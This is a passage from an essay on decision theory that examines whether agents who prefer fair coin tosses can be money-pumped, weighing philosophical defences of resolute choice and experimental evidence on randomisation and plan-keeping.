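The agent prefers the toss beforehand, but is tempted to choose R once the coin has landed. If she looks ahead and accepts separability, she will predict this and choose R at the start, which implies that she should never toss the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson think this reasoning is too pessimistic. People use coins to treat each other fairly all the time, even though they can always ask afterwards whether to stick to the result.

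They explain this by pointing out that the toss gives B and G each a chance of the good. If that chance is valuable in itself, and not just as a means to the good, then part of its value does not depend on how the coin lands, so even the loser has gained something. On some moral views, the fairness of the toss is a further benefit, which belongs to nobody in particular and also remains however the coin lands. If the decision-maker gave the good to R after the toss, she would "relinquish or destroy" these benefits just to avoid slight damage to the good. Keeping to the result is therefore her best option at that point. She can predict that she will think so, which makes it sensible to toss the coin in the first place.

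On this account, the agent can be both sophisticated and resolute. She predicts her later choice as a sophisticated agent would, and she expects to carry out her plan. Bradley and Stefánsson credit the idea to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, who calls it wise choice.

One difficulty is that nobody can destroy a past benefit. Suppose the coin has landed heads, so that B should get the good. G's chance is over, and giving the good to R does not change the chance G had. The argument is more convincing as a claim about what it takes to have a chance at all. If the decision-maker was always going to end up choosing R, the toss could not have affected the outcome, and B and G never had a chance. Likewise, if the couple would move to Atlanta whichever way the coin landed, Bob never had a chance of living in Boston. A couple that values giving him a real chance must therefore be disposed to refuse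 the swap.

Still, this is a reason to be disposed to keep to the result, and someone with that disposition might abandon it just once. Bradley and Stefánsson mention another reason, from Ittay Nissan-Rozen, that covers this case. Once the coin has landed heads, the good belongs to B, so giving it to anyone else would take away something B owns, regardless of how it affected the chances.

They also respond to the objection that, if a toss was better than choosing B directly, the agent should toss again once the first toss has chosen B. They reply that a second toss would make the chances unequal. B would get the good only by winning both tosses, so B's chance would be one quarter and G's would be three quarters. The same thing happens to Alice and Bob in the table above. If they toss again after heads, their chance of living in Atlanta is only one quarter, and their score falls from 0.510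 to 0.464.

This answer assumes that G would have kept the good if the first toss had landed tails. A decision-maker who tosses again after either result gives B and G even chances, so Bradley and Stefánsson can't accuse her of favouring G. But the second toss gives her nothing that the first didn't, and the same reasoning would lead her to a third. If an exploiter charges for each toss, she is only paying him to delay the decision. The appeal to ownership avoids this complication, because B has won the good regardless of what she would have done after tails.

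Bradley and Stefánsson's defence is narrower than Machina's. They do not extend it to people who violate independence because they dislike risk or regret. A chance event in the past does not change whether such a person can still avoid a risk, so Bradley and Stefánsson see no reason for the later choice to depend on it. By the same reasoning, the risk-seeking agent with the two bets on a horse has no reason to turn down a new trade after the toss, because the trade would not take away a chance that anyone else had.

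### Gustafsson's objections

*Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes several ways of being resolute and rejects them all. The simplest is to follow the plan even when one would now prefer not to. Gustafsson assumes that each outcome's description already includes everything the agent cares about. If the couple still prefers Atlanta after tails, staying in Boston means choosing what they want less, which he considers irrational.

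He also considers the reply that the plan has served them well. They had reason to adopt it before the toss, because it scored higher than choosing Atlanta outright. But he points out that after tails, the choice left to them is between following the plan to Boston and switching to Atlanta, which they prefer. So their reason for making the plan need not be a reason for carrying it out.

The best reply is to deny that the couple prefers Atlanta at that point. They prefer Atlanta to Boston when those are the only possibilities there have ever been. After a toss they rank complete lotteries, and by that ranking they want to stay in Boston. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) gives a more general argument for this reply. It distinguishes agents who value uncertain prospects only for their possible outcomes from agents whose attitudes to those prospects are part of what they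 ultimately want. For the second kind, ending up with a worse outcome doesn't show that their choices over time are irrational. Alice and Bob can use this defence if they value Bob's chance for its own sake. A couple that tossed the coin merely to end an argument can't, and they should go to Atlanta if both now agree on it.

The couple might instead say that "Boston, as we planned" is better than "Atlanta, against our plan". Gustafsson objects that this means caring about a plan for its own sake. Having decided to do something is not a reason to do it now, and the couple's reasons for the decision may have lapsed. He makes a similar objection to agents who turn down a trade just to avoid being pumped. By the time of the trade, they may have already lost the chance to keep the original option for free, and that loss is then a sunk cost.

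Both objections seem right, but a fair-minded couple doesn't need to care about plans or exploitation. Suppose Alice and Bob toss a coin between two restaurants they both like equally, then notice that the losing one is closer. They can go there without wronging anybody, although they had planned otherwise. But if the coin has given Bob the city he wanted, he loses if they drop the plan. Gustafsson's own rule is to treat two outcomes as the same only if rationality requires indifference between them. So the dispute is about whether it is reasonable to prefer a city that someone won fairly, which depends on what belongs in the description of an outcome.

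Another way to be resolute is to make a plan that one can't abandon. Gustafsson replies that this changes the problem. In the original case, the couple could only accept or refuse the exploiter's offers of a toss and, later, a swap. If they can also bind themselves to a plan, they have an extra option at the start. One can also set the price of that option so high that the couple won't pay it, which returns them to the original problem. He says much the same about agents who change their preferences to fit the plan. He adds that if they have to acquire new preferences to escape exploitation, that suggests something was wrong with the old ones.

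This is a good objection to the binding agreement with the neighbour, which is an additional contract with its own cost, but it does not affect a couple that simply declines the swap. They can still accept it after tails, and they turn it down because of what they value. Bradley and Stefánsson's decision-maker likewise expects to keep to the coin because she will judge that to be best, not because she will have no choice. *On The Independence Axiom* compares resolute agents to anyone who keeps a commitment that has become burdensome but was worth making. Few people would say that someone who keeps a promise is unable to break it.

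Gustafsson objects less strongly to agents who follow a plan only as long as they don't prefer to depart from it. Such a policy would be enough to keep Diamond's government to its plan, because the government is indifferent between its two citizens after the toss. He grants that such an agent doesn't choose against its preferences, and objects only that departing from the plan would be no less rational.

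### Conditions weaker than separability

If agents may take any past risk into account, they may seem able to justify almost anything. Gul and Lantto agree with Machina that separability is too strong a requirement, but look for weaker conditions that agents who consider past risks should still meet. Their agent faces decisions in two stages, with some uncertainty resolved in between. It chooses a complete plan, follows it, and ranks plans only by the odds they give of each sum of money. It prefers better odds of more money, and its preferences are continuous.

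One of the conditions concerns how plans combine. A commuter has two equally good plans, both better than any other: drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. Driving if it rains and walking if it is sunny should then be just as good, because the commuter will face only one kind of weather. If this holds for every problem, the agent can work out what to do in the rain without first deciding what it would do in the sun.

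Alice and Bob violate this condition as soon as they toss a coin. They have four plans.

| On heads | On tails | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | Boston | 0.510 |
| Boston | Atlanta | 0.510 |
| Atlanta | Atlanta | 0.332 |
| Boston | Boston | 0.300 |

The first two plans are both best. By the condition, Alice and Bob may therefore follow the first plan if the coin lands heads and the second if it lands tails. This combined plan gives them Atlanta either way, so Atlanta either way should also be best, but it scores only 0.332. Any agent that strictly prefers a fair coin toss to each of its outcomes has the same problem.

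Another of Gul and Lantto's conditions, weak consequentialism, applies when an agent reaches a later choice at which its best original lottery is still available and every other option was also available at the start. The agent may then choose that lottery again. They argue that Machina's reasons for taking past risks into account don't apply here. The agent can't be disappointed, because its best original lottery is still available, and it can't be elated, because it has no new options.

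Suppose Alice and Bob can take Atlanta outright or toss a coin. If it lands tails, they go to Boston. If it lands heads, they can take Atlanta or toss again between the two cities. Their best plan is to toss once and keep the result, which is a fair toss between the cities. After heads, they can choose between Atlanta and a fair toss, both of which were available at the start. Weak consequentialism therefore requires that tossing again be at least as good as keeping Atlanta. But by the couple's original ranking, tossing again would lower the score of the whole plan from 0.510 to 0.464.

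The remaining condition allows the agent to use a different utility function for each decision problem, as long as it maximises expected utility within that problem. The utility function might depend, for instance, on how much the agent is used to having. But even then, the agent can't rank a coin toss strictly above both of its outcomes when all three are available.

Gul and Lantto prove that an agent like theirs meets all three conditions if it satisfies betweenness and none of them if it doesn't. Machina defends both people who make the usual choices in the Allais paradox but satisfy betweenness and people who prefer mixtures. The first group can refuse to reopen a decision while meeting all three conditions, but the second can't, because preferring mixtures violates betweenness.

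The practical drawback is that Alice and Bob can't decide what to do after heads without considering what they would have done after tails. Even if they follow Machina's rule, they can end up with a worse plan than one available to them. Suppose the exploiter offers a new toss for 0.02 after either result, and the couple believes they would have bought one after tails. Keeping Atlanta after heads then gives the whole plan a score of only 0.464, because Alice would have had a second chance after losing and Bob would not, while buying a toss gives it 0.490. So they buy, and for the same reason they would buy after tails if they believed they would have bought after heads. Each purchase makes sense given the other, although refusing both times would score 0.510. They have to choose both answers together as one plan and rely on themselves to follow it.

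That is inconvenient, but it is hard to see as a mistake. Gul and Lantto present the condition on combining plans as a way to keep decisions simple, but a parent who tosses a coin for a treat can easily remember what heads and tails meant. Gul and Lantto also treat Machina's mother as a special case. They say in a footnote that arguments like hers against weak consequentialism seem to rest on fairness in sharing out indivisible prizes, and are perhaps less relevant to a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. So they do not claim to have shown that she is unreasonable. The theorem is a stronger objection to an agent who likes mixtures for reasons unrelated to fairness, such as the risk-seeking one, because that agent can't appeal to this exception.

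### When there was no plan

Refusal is harder to justify when the couple had not planned anything. In Garrabrant's extreme version of the California case, Bob gets the job and the couple decides to move without ever discussing Atlanta or Boston. Then the money behind the job disappears overnight and the employer withdraws the offer. Garrabrant suggests that they might ask what they would have chosen if they had considered this possibility in advance, and then choose that, which would mean moving to Atlanta.

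An agent that is resolute only in the sense of carrying out its actual plans has no plan to carry out here, so it would compare the two cities afresh and choose Boston. Machina's rule agrees with Garrabrant's answer, because Bob did have a chance of California, whether or not anyone had thought about what to do without it. Lotito describes Machina's model as substantially equivalent to Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice. The two agree when the agent has made a plan, but they give different answers in this case if resoluteness requires an actual plan.

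What one would have planned depends on when one would have made the plan. With the utilities used earlier for the California case, Atlanta is the better fallback only if Bob's chance of getting the job is above one in six. In the week before the employer decided, they put it at 80 per cent, which favours Atlanta. Before he applied, they might have put it at 10 per cent, which favours Boston. Alice can insist on the later date and Bob on the earlier one. If they had made a plan, its date would settle the matter. Without one, they need some other reason to prefer one date, and they cannot get it from the score.

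A coin tossed before any plan is made is even worse. Suppose a coin fell out of Bob's pocket this morning and landed tails, and this evening the couple starts to discuss where to live. They agree they would have been glad to let a coin decide. But they could have used it in two equally good ways, with tails meaning either Boston or Atlanta. Bradley and Stefánsson's account implies that whoever now says what tails would have meant is simply choosing the city.

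They can toss another coin. The coin that fell out of Bob's pocket gave neither of them a chance, so the new toss is really the first, and this time nobody can object that a second toss would turn even chances into three quarters and one quarter. If someone charges them for the new toss, they are paying for something they did not already have.

None of this exposes a couple to a money pump if they keep the plans they actually made. In a money pump, the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance, so Alice and Bob can always make a plan before the coin lands. They need Garrabrant's further step only if they also want to be fair about chances they never thought to plan for.

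## What people do after the coin has landed

A real couple might toss a coin, accept the result and ignore the exploiter. To profit from selling tosses, he needs people who want a toss, want to reopen the choice once they know the result, and will pay to do so. To sell a lock, he needs people who want a toss, expect to reopen the choice, and will pay to be prevented from doing so. Economists have tested each of these steps in experiments, but usually only one or two at a time.

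### Sharing out lottery tickets

*When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to testing a whole scheme. In the study, 702 subjects at the University of California, San Diego, divided chances of a $10 donation between two poor families in Kenya. Each task had 20 lottery tickets, one of which would win the donation for the family holding it. A computer had already assigned ten tickets, usually unequally, and the subject assigned the other ten. Subjects had seen photographs of a group that included both families but did not know which was which, so they had no reason to favour either.

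Suppose the computer gives all ten of its tickets to family A. The subject can even the odds only by giving all ten of hers to family B. If the winning ticket is one of hers, B has won. But suppose the researchers let her reassign her tickets before they reveal which one won. If she gives five to each family, each again has an even chance of winning, as if she had tossed a new coin.

Most subjects changed their allocation when given such a chance. A group of 71 made eight allocations before learning about the draw, and about two thirds of their choices in the last four tasks evened the overall odds. The researchers then unexpectedly returned to those four tasks and told subjects whether the winning ticket was one of theirs. When it was, subjects could confirm or change their allocation. They changed 68.3 per cent of these allocations, usually to an even split of their own ten tickets. In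 the final task, the computer had given all its tickets to one family, so anyone who had evened the odds now knew who had won. Subjects still changed 67.6 per cent of the allocations in that task.

Three other groups did much the same, although they had already practised allocating tickets after a draw. Across all 239 subjects, subjects switched from even overall odds to an even split in 44.3 per cent of the choices. They evened the overall odds and then stood by the result in only 17.2 per cent.

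A subject who changes the allocation undoes what she set out to do. If A holds the computer's ten tickets and she always splits her own tickets after learning that one of them won, A's overall chance is 75 per cent and B's is 25 per cent. If each family has a utility of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, the geometric score of the whole plan falls from 0.5 to √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. After the draw, though, leaving the prize with B scores 0 and splitting the tickets scores 0.5, so a couple that used the score and considered only what could still happen would also split them.

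The subject could have given the families the same 75 and 25 per cent chances at the start by assigning five tickets to each, but subjects rarely chose that before the draw. If somebody charges her for the change, she pays for chances she could have had for free and turned down.

### What subjects would give up

Andreoni and colleagues also put a price on these preferences to test whether they were strict. They changed the size of the donation instead of paying or charging the subject, because some subjects would care more than others about giving up their own money to help a family.

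| What the subject could do | Subjects | Refused for ten cents |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw, move all her tickets to the family she had given fewer, for a larger prize | 72 | 75% |
| After revising, move all her tickets in the same way, for a larger prize | 70 | 67% |
| After revising, return to her original allocation, to avoid a cut in the prize | 55 | 56% |

The offer before the draw tests whether people want the mixture. Subjects refused it 47 per cent of the time even when accepting would have raised the prize by $5. For example, if the computer had given eight tickets to A and two to B, a subject who had evened the odds would have had to raise A's chance to 90 per cent to get the extra $5. Someone using Alice and Bob's score would also refuse this offer. Even odds give each family an expected $5, which scores 5, while a 90 per cent chance of $15 for one family and a 10 per cent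 chance for the other scores √(13.50 × 1.50) = 4.5.

The offer to return to the original allocation comes closest to testing whether people will pay to reopen a choice. In 56 per cent of these tasks, subjects kept their revision even though it reduced the prize by ten cents, so they were not merely breaking a tie. But the ten cents came out of a donation to a Kenyan family, so the result does not show how much of their own money people would pay an exploiter.

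Unlike Alice and Bob, the subjects also had nothing to win or lose themselves. Andreoni and colleagues leave open whether people with a stake would keep switching or would settle on whichever view of fairness suited them. They know of one earlier experiment, by Trautmann and van de Kuilen, in which players divided money they might receive themselves. Some players revised their choices after the uncertainty was resolved, but not very often, and self-interest could explain the revisions as well as fairness could.

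### Who wants a lock

Another 72 subjects first made four allocations that they could later revise. In four more tasks, they could choose in advance whether to keep the option to revise. They asked to give it up 40.6 per cent of the time and to keep it 30.2 per cent of the time, and otherwise said they didn't care. The share of allocations they revised fell from 65.3 to 36.8 per cent.

In theory, an exploiter selling a way to commit should find the best customers among subjects who had twice revised their choice in the earlier tasks from even overall odds to an even split. These subjects chose to bind themselves only 17 per cent of the time, and more than half the time they asked to stay free. Subjects who had never revised chose to bind themselves more than 65 per cent of the time, but Andreoni and colleagues suspect that many of them just wanted to avoid entering their choice twice.

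Some people nevertheless wanted to bind themselves. When subjects could do so, the share of choices revised from even odds to an even split fell from 36.8 to 17.4 per cent, so some must have given up a revision they would otherwise have made.

Among another 79 subjects, about 80 per cent of those who had asked to be bound, or to stay free, would not switch to the other option for an extra 25 cents on the prize. Some people will therefore give up a little of a family's donation to be bound, and others will give up as much to stay free. The wish to stay free was stronger among subjects who had already switched from even odds to an even split, so an exploiter might do better by charging them to keep the choice open.

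Subjects also planned to revise their first allocation. Before the draw, Andreoni and colleagues asked 46 subjects what to do with their tickets if one of those tickets won. In 57 per cent of cases subjects chose to split them evenly, and in only 16 per cent they chose to even the overall odds. When subjects explained their revisions, none mentioned any tension with the first allocation. One wrote, "I used the same logic as I did before". The researchers conclude that the most common attitude is a simple rule of treating people equally when only luck has made them unequal. Subjects apply the rule to all 20 tickets before the draw and, afterwards, to the tickets that can still win.

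Foresight doesn't protect such people from the money pump. The sophisticated couple pays for a lock because it thinks its later choice could undo its plan. Someone who follows the rule foresees her later choice and approves of it, so she would refuse the lock but might buy a second toss.

The experiment does not cover the scheme in which Alice and Bob pay to leave Boston. They prefer Atlanta to Boston, so after the coin lands tails they want Atlanta specifically. The subjects had no favourite between the families, and those who reopened the choice mostly wanted new odds.

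### Randomising when one option is plainly better

People also randomise when nobody else is affected. In Agranov, Healy and Nielsen's *Stable Randomization*, 84 subjects at Ohio State University made the same choice 20 times on one screen, knowing that at most one would count for payment. Some choices were between a safe $15 and a gamble on $25 or $5. In others, both options were gambles on $25 or $5, but one had a better chance of paying $25. Subjects also played games with the same payoffs. The researchers call a subject a mixer if she chose her more frequent option fewer than 18 times out of 20.

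On this definition, 52 per cent of subjects mixed in every kind of task and 17 per cent never did. Mixing between the safe sum and the gamble did not noticeably reduce their expected earnings. But 64 per cent also mixed between two bets when one was plainly better. When one bet had an 80 per cent chance of winning $25 and the other had a 20 per cent chance, those who mixed chose the better bet 15.5 times out of 20 on average. That cut their chance of winning the $25 from 80 to 66.5 per cent and their expected earnings by $2.70.

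Someone who cares only about the final odds and prefers more money to less would not want that mixture. Subjects also did not seem to want the worse bet on its own. When 93 other people made each choice once, at least 91 per cent picked the better bet at every level of odds.

Agranov and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for why subjects mixed their choices. The first was that subjects thought one bet was due to win after the other had won several times. However, another 84 subjects mixed just as much when a single draw settled all twenty choices. The second was that subjects assumed anyone who asks the same question twenty times wants varied answers. In an online version, the researchers asked 78 people to choose the same bet every time as a favour, and they mixed about as much as 82 others who were not asked.

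Taking the choices one at a time did reduce some of the mixing. Before making each choice once, the 93 subjects had also gone through the twenty repetitions in sequence, learning after each choice whether it was the one that counted. In this sequence, 41 per cent mixed between a better and a worse bet, compared with 64 per cent in the original experiment, and the share stayed low when they went back to making all twenty choices together. Mixing between the safe sum and the gamble did not fall significantly. Agranov and colleagues infer that this mixing reflects a real preference, while some of the mixing with worse bets came from not thinking about each choice as the one that might count.

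People who consistently mix their choices may not prefer mixtures in the way Alice and Bob do. Suppose a subject can set her chance of winning $25 anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent by varying how often she picks the better bet, and she chooses 60 per cent. If the range narrows to 25 to 75 per cent, she should choose 60 per cent again if she cares only about the final odds, because it is still available. Among subjects whose choices allowed this check, 82 per cent of comparisons failed it. No fixed ranking of final odds, including the geometric score, can produce such choices. A model in which people enjoy the act of randomising fits better, though the researchers find it unsatisfying because it doesn't explain why people enjoy randomising.

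An exploiter who saw someone spread her choices over two bets would therefore learn little about what he could sell her. She might be making a mistake that she would correct if he asked her to choose once. Or she might enjoy varying her choices, and so get something for the price of each toss. The experiment tests only whether people want to randomise. The researchers didn't offer to reverse the choice that counted, and mixing cost subjects only what they lost by taking worse bets.

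### Whether people look back

Andreoni's subjects changed their first allocation more often than not when they had the chance. Experiments on private gambles help show whether people keep to their plans when fairness is not involved. They mostly use the common ratio effect, a form of the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a safe sum to a larger one that is only likely, but switch to the larger sum when both chances shrink in the same proportion.

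Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, gave different groups of subjects different versions of such a problem, with real money, to find out which principle of choice over time people break when they show this effect. Subjects broke timing independence, which requires people to choose the same way whether they commit before a risk resolves or decide afterwards. Hey and Paradiso, in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, also concluded from an experiment that people do not satisfy this principle. An exploiter depends on this kind of difference between what people want beforehand and what they want later.

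He also depends on separability. If people weighed the whole gamble after part of it was over, as Machina recommends, they would not want to reopen it. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010), in *Are Bygones Bygones?*, tested this with 377 subjects at the University of Nottingham, each of whom faced a single paid task. One group chose between £8 for sure and an 80 per cent chance of £14. The other two groups first faced a risk that left them a 25 per cent chance of reaching the same choice. One of these groups picked one square from eight on a screen, six of which were losing squares. The other picked six squares, one after another, from eight that included only one losing square.

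| What came before the choice | Subjects who chose | Took the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 | 56% |
| One risky pick | 50 | 48% |
| Six risky picks | 46 | 52% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. Machina's rule predicts that people who show the common ratio effect will gamble more after surviving a risk, and these subjects did show the effect. In hypothetical questions at the end, a little over half chose a gamble like this one over a sure sum, but about 88 per cent chose the gamble when the chances of both prizes were much smaller. If everyone had taken the earlier risk into account, the survivors should have gambled at roughly that higher rate. Only 4 of the 144 subjects who made a choice mentioned anything that had happened earlier when asked to explain it.

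With groups of this size, the test could easily miss a minority who follow Machina's rule. If a fifth of the survivors had followed it, the share of gamblers would have risen by only about seven percentage points. The result counts against the rule as a description of how most people treat private gambles. It does not show how a couple would treat a city that one of them had won fairly, because nobody else lost when a subject survived the risk.

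### Naive, resolute and sophisticated people

An exploiter would like to know which type of agent he faces. In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Lotito (2007) tried to identify the type of each of 50 students at the University of York, using decision trees that contain something very like a money pump.

In one example, a student first chooses between a 25 per cent chance of £31, with £1 otherwise, and going on. If she goes on, she has a 75 per cent chance of getting nothing. Otherwise she chooses between £30 for sure and an 80 per cent chance of £50. Suppose she initially likes the overall 20 per cent chance of £50 best, but will prefer the £30 if she gets to choose again. If she is naive, she goes on, intending to gamble, and then takes the £30. This gives her a 25 per cent chance of £30 and otherwise nothing, which is £1 less in either case than the opening offer. If she is resolute,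 she goes on and gambles as planned. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would take the £30, so she accepts the opening offer.

The students made choices in 12 decision trees and bid for the right to play each one, which showed how much they valued it. Hey and Lotito then worked out which type best fitted each student's 24 answers. The best fit was naive for 25 students, resolute for 20 and sophisticated for 5. Students who maximise expected utility behave the same way whichever type they are, so the results are more informative for the 28 students whose answers clearly departed from expected utility theory. Of these, 15 were naive, 12 resolute and only 1 sophisticated.

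Any one student's label is uncertain, because people in such experiments often give different answers when asked the same question twice. Still, if the proportions are roughly right, a seller of tosses has many more potential customers than a seller of locks, since only sophisticated people need a lock. About two in five students would buy neither.

The proportions may depend heavily on the task. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, had people divide a sum of money in two stages, with a chance event in between. They found that most were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated, and few were naive or myopic.

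Many people in these studies stuck to a plan, whereas the Nottingham subjects ignored the past, perhaps because they had no occasion to make a plan. The York students in the earlier study spent 15 minutes on each set of four trees and could practise playing them. Hey and Lotito, who had not expected so many to be resolute, think the students used this time to work out a strategy and saw that it was better to keep to it. Alice and Bob may be more like the York students, because they would have to agree on what heads and tails mean before tossing a coin.

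Hey and Lotito designed their trees around the common ratio effect, which people can show without liking coin tosses. In both York studies, subjects chose only for themselves, so changing their minds would not have deprived anyone else of a fair chance.

### The sale that these experiments leave out

None of these researchers sold subjects a coin toss, waited for the result and then charged them their own money to undo it. Andreoni's subjects wanted to randomize and then to reopen the result, and many would reduce the prize slightly to do so, but the money was a donation to strangers. Although the students in Hey and Lotito's experiment could lose their own money by abandoning a plan, they were not choosing between options for two people.

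Alice and Bob's case also involves a negotiation, because after a Boston result the exploiter needs Bob's agreement as well as Alice's. That agreement is built into the score, which represents the couple as one agent. Andreoni's subjects each decided alone, and the family that was about to lose its prize had no say. An experiment on the couple's own scheme would need two people who must share one result, who jointly rank one option above the other, and who know before the toss that somebody will offer to reverse it for a fee.

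## Whether the losses are real

Even if a couple paid an exploiter in such an experiment, the payment alone would not show that they had made a mistake. Alice and Bob's loss depends on what they could have had instead, and on whose ranking one uses to compare that with what they got.

### What each couple loses

The table compares the myopic couple, which buys a toss for 0.02 and pays 0.01 to leave Boston, with the sophisticated couple, which pays 0.05 to lock in a free toss. It uses three standards: how the couple ranks the final outcomes, the couple's score before the toss, and each member's own expected utility.

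| What the couple does | What it could have had instead | Final outcome | Score before the toss | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic: buys the toss and undoes Boston | Atlanta, with no fee | Worse on heads and on tails | 0.292, not 0.332 | 0.895, not 0.920 | 0.095, not 0.120 |
| Sophisticated: pays for the lock | The free toss, if it kept the result | Worse on heads and on tails | 0.460, not 0.510 | 0.46, not 0.51 | 0.46, not 0.51 |
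| Sophisticated: pays for the lock | Atlanta either way, because it would swap | Worse on heads and on tails | 0.460, not 0.332 | 0.46, not 0.92 | 0.46, not 0.12 |

The myopic couple loses by every standard, including Alice's and Bob's own. But a couple with the same preferences and a little foresight would have refused both offers, so the loss is mainly evidence against myopia.

The locked toss also leaves the sophisticated couple worse off by every standard than a free toss whose result the couple keeps. But the locked toss gives the couple a higher score than Atlanta, where they would have ended up without the lock. The couple still ranks the final outcome below Atlanta whichever way the coin lands. Its members also disagree about the purchase, which raises Bob's expected utility by 0.34 and lowers Alice's by 0.46. If the decision were Alice's alone, she would turn down the lock and wait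 for the swap. The fee is a small part of her loss, since even a free lock would lower her expected utility by 0.41.

A couple can also lose without paying anyone. A sophisticated couple that stays in Atlanta because it can't trust itself to honour a toss loses more, by its own score before the toss, than the myopic couple does.

### When a fair chance is part of the outcome

Someone who sympathises with the couple may object that the table includes the city and the fee but not whether Bob had a fair chance. Suppose the couple values Atlanta at 0.332 and Boston at 0.300 when it simply chooses them, but values either city at 0.510 when a fair toss selected it and the couple honours the result. The toss is then worth 0.510 whichever way it lands, so an expected utility maximiser would choose it too. The couple no longer violates independence, because the toss is not a mixture of "Atlanta, simply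 chosen" and "Boston, simply chosen".

Bradley and Stefánsson accept this way of describing the case but do not insist on it. They point out that anyone who uses the richer description for the series of choices must also use it for the single choice between a toss and a city. On that description, a couple that stays in Boston formally satisfies separability, because moving to Atlanta would give up the benefit of the fair chance. They concede that staying may still conflict with the idea behind separability, since the benefit comes from something in the past.

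It is less clear that the richer description helps a couple that *pays*. The lock gives Bob a chance he would not have if the couple would otherwise go to Atlanta however the coin landed, but it adds nothing to a free toss that the couple honours. A couple that valued a fairly won Boston at 0.510 would not give it up for an Atlanta worth 0.332, so it would not need a lock.

But the two fair outcomes only have to average 0.510. If a fairly won Atlanta were worth more than 0.688, a fairly won Boston would be worth less than 0.332, so the couple would overrule the coin after tails and would need a lock to have a fair toss. The defence therefore works best if, as Bradley and Stefánsson claim, a fair chance also benefits the person who loses. The defence doesn't help the myopic couple, which undoes every Boston result and so never gives Bob a chance.

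One reader who replied to Garrabrant proposed a similar description of the California case, in which the couple's utilities depend on whether Bob got the job offer. The outcome must also include the odds of an offer, because the couple's choice of fallback depends on how likely the job was. One such outcome is "Atlanta, after losing an 80 per cent chance of California".

At its limit, this method includes the whole lottery in the description of each of its outcomes. In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma objects that this is an unnatural account of what people care about, and that the outcomes multiply until very little about choice follows from the theory. No two choices can conflict if every lottery has its own set of outcomes that no other lottery shares.

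### Which differences may count

The professor who pays $20 to keep his first contract could use the same trick. He could say that he dislikes "the first contract with $20 less, when I could have kept it for free", and turn the dean down. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson replies that if there were no limits on such descriptions, any series of choices would be compatible with any requirement of rationality.

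Gustafsson counts outcomes as different only where it can be rational to care about the difference. He gives the example of someone who would rather stay at home than go to Rome, would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. These preferences look cyclic, but staying at home may be cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering and not when it is Rome. If so, Gustafsson allows this person to treat the two ways of staying at home as different outcomes. The cowardice makes them different, not the mere fact that mountaineering was an option.

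By the same reasoning, Alice and Bob may distinguish a Boston that Bob won fairly from one that he did not, as long as it is reasonable to care about that. The rule cannot settle whether it is, because applying the rule already requires a view about what is reasonable to care about. Gustafsson acknowledges that restricting what people may prefer in this way departs from a purely formal decision theory.

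Gustafsson is more explicit about chances in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* (2021), a paper on distributing benefits. He argues that once a chance event is over, there is no compelling reason to give any weight to what people could expect before it, and that only what the remaining choice can affect should matter. Bradley and Stefánsson think a concern for equal chances is rationally permissible, though not required, and that it still counts after the toss.

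Bradley and Stefánsson's view implies that the couple may toss the coin but should then refuse the swap, while Gustafsson's implies that the couple should take the swap and should not have wanted the toss. Neither view gives much support to a couple that wants the toss, would undo it by swapping, and pays to prevent itself from doing so.

### Failing by one's own standards

Thoma offers that couple a better defence, based on her distinction between agents who value gambles in their own right and agents who value them only for their outcomes. For her, instrumental rationality means serving one's ends, whatever they are.

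Her example is an agent called Frieda, who has the preferences of the Allais paradox. Frieda prefers a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. But if she first learns that one of the 11 relevant tickets out of 100 has come up, she prefers $1 million for sure to a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. If she foresees this switch, she will pay a small fee before the draw to bind herself to the gamble. Whichever ticket comes up, she has less than if she had kept the fee and gambled anyway.

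Suppose that gambles are among Frieda's ends. If these are the gambles still open to her at each moment, paying the fee best serves the ends she has before the draw, and taking the $1 million would best serve the ends she has afterwards. If they are always the gambles that were open at the start, she will gamble as planned and needs no lock. Either way, she does what best serves her ends. If she has ends of both kinds, she must compromise between them, but that gives her no reason to adopt preferences that satisfy independence.

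Alice and Bob could also say that paying the 0.05 is not a mistake. Before the toss, they want each of them to have an even chance. Once the coin has landed on Boston, they want the better of two cities. They pay to protect the first aim from the second, just as a householder may reasonably buy a door lock even though he would be better off if nobody stole.

Thoma agrees that if only outcomes are ends, the fee shows something wrong with Frieda's choices, because she ends up with less money in every case. Thoma rejects Teddy Seidenfeld's reply that the free plan was never available. It was unavailable only because Frieda always follows her current preference between gambles, and if gambles are not ends, she doesn't have to. An agent that wants only cookies can reasonably keep 40 or risk them on a coin toss for 100. Likewise, Frieda can refuse to pay the fee and then either gamble or take the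 $1 million, without changing her preferences.

This part of the argument helps Frieda more than it helps Alice and Bob. Her later choice is between a gamble and a sure sum, and reasonable people differ on such choices. After tails, the couple chooses between two certain outcomes and ranks Atlanta above Boston, so it should go to Atlanta if only outcomes count.

Thoma holds that if only outcomes are ends, an agent must respect state-wise dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as good in every state and better in some. Such an agent should not prefer the toss in the first place. For the couple, Atlanta for certain is as good as the toss if the coin lands heads and better if it lands tails, so preferring the toss violates the principle even if no one tries to exploit them. Diamond's government also violates it, because it strictly prefers the toss despite being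 indifferent between the two results in every state.

A couple that prefers a coin flip to either of two certain outcomes must therefore count chances among its ends or write them into the outcomes. Thoma herself gives the best objection to the first option. If preferences between gambles are beyond criticism, no general principle constrains them, not even state-wise dominance. An agent might want certainty so much that it accepts a sure outcome worse than anything the gamble could have produced. Or someone who tosses a coin to decide which of two friends gets candy might refuse to add free candy to one side, because the two chances would no longer be equally good. Neither agent fails by their own standards, so showing that Alice and Bob don't fail by theirs does little to defend them.

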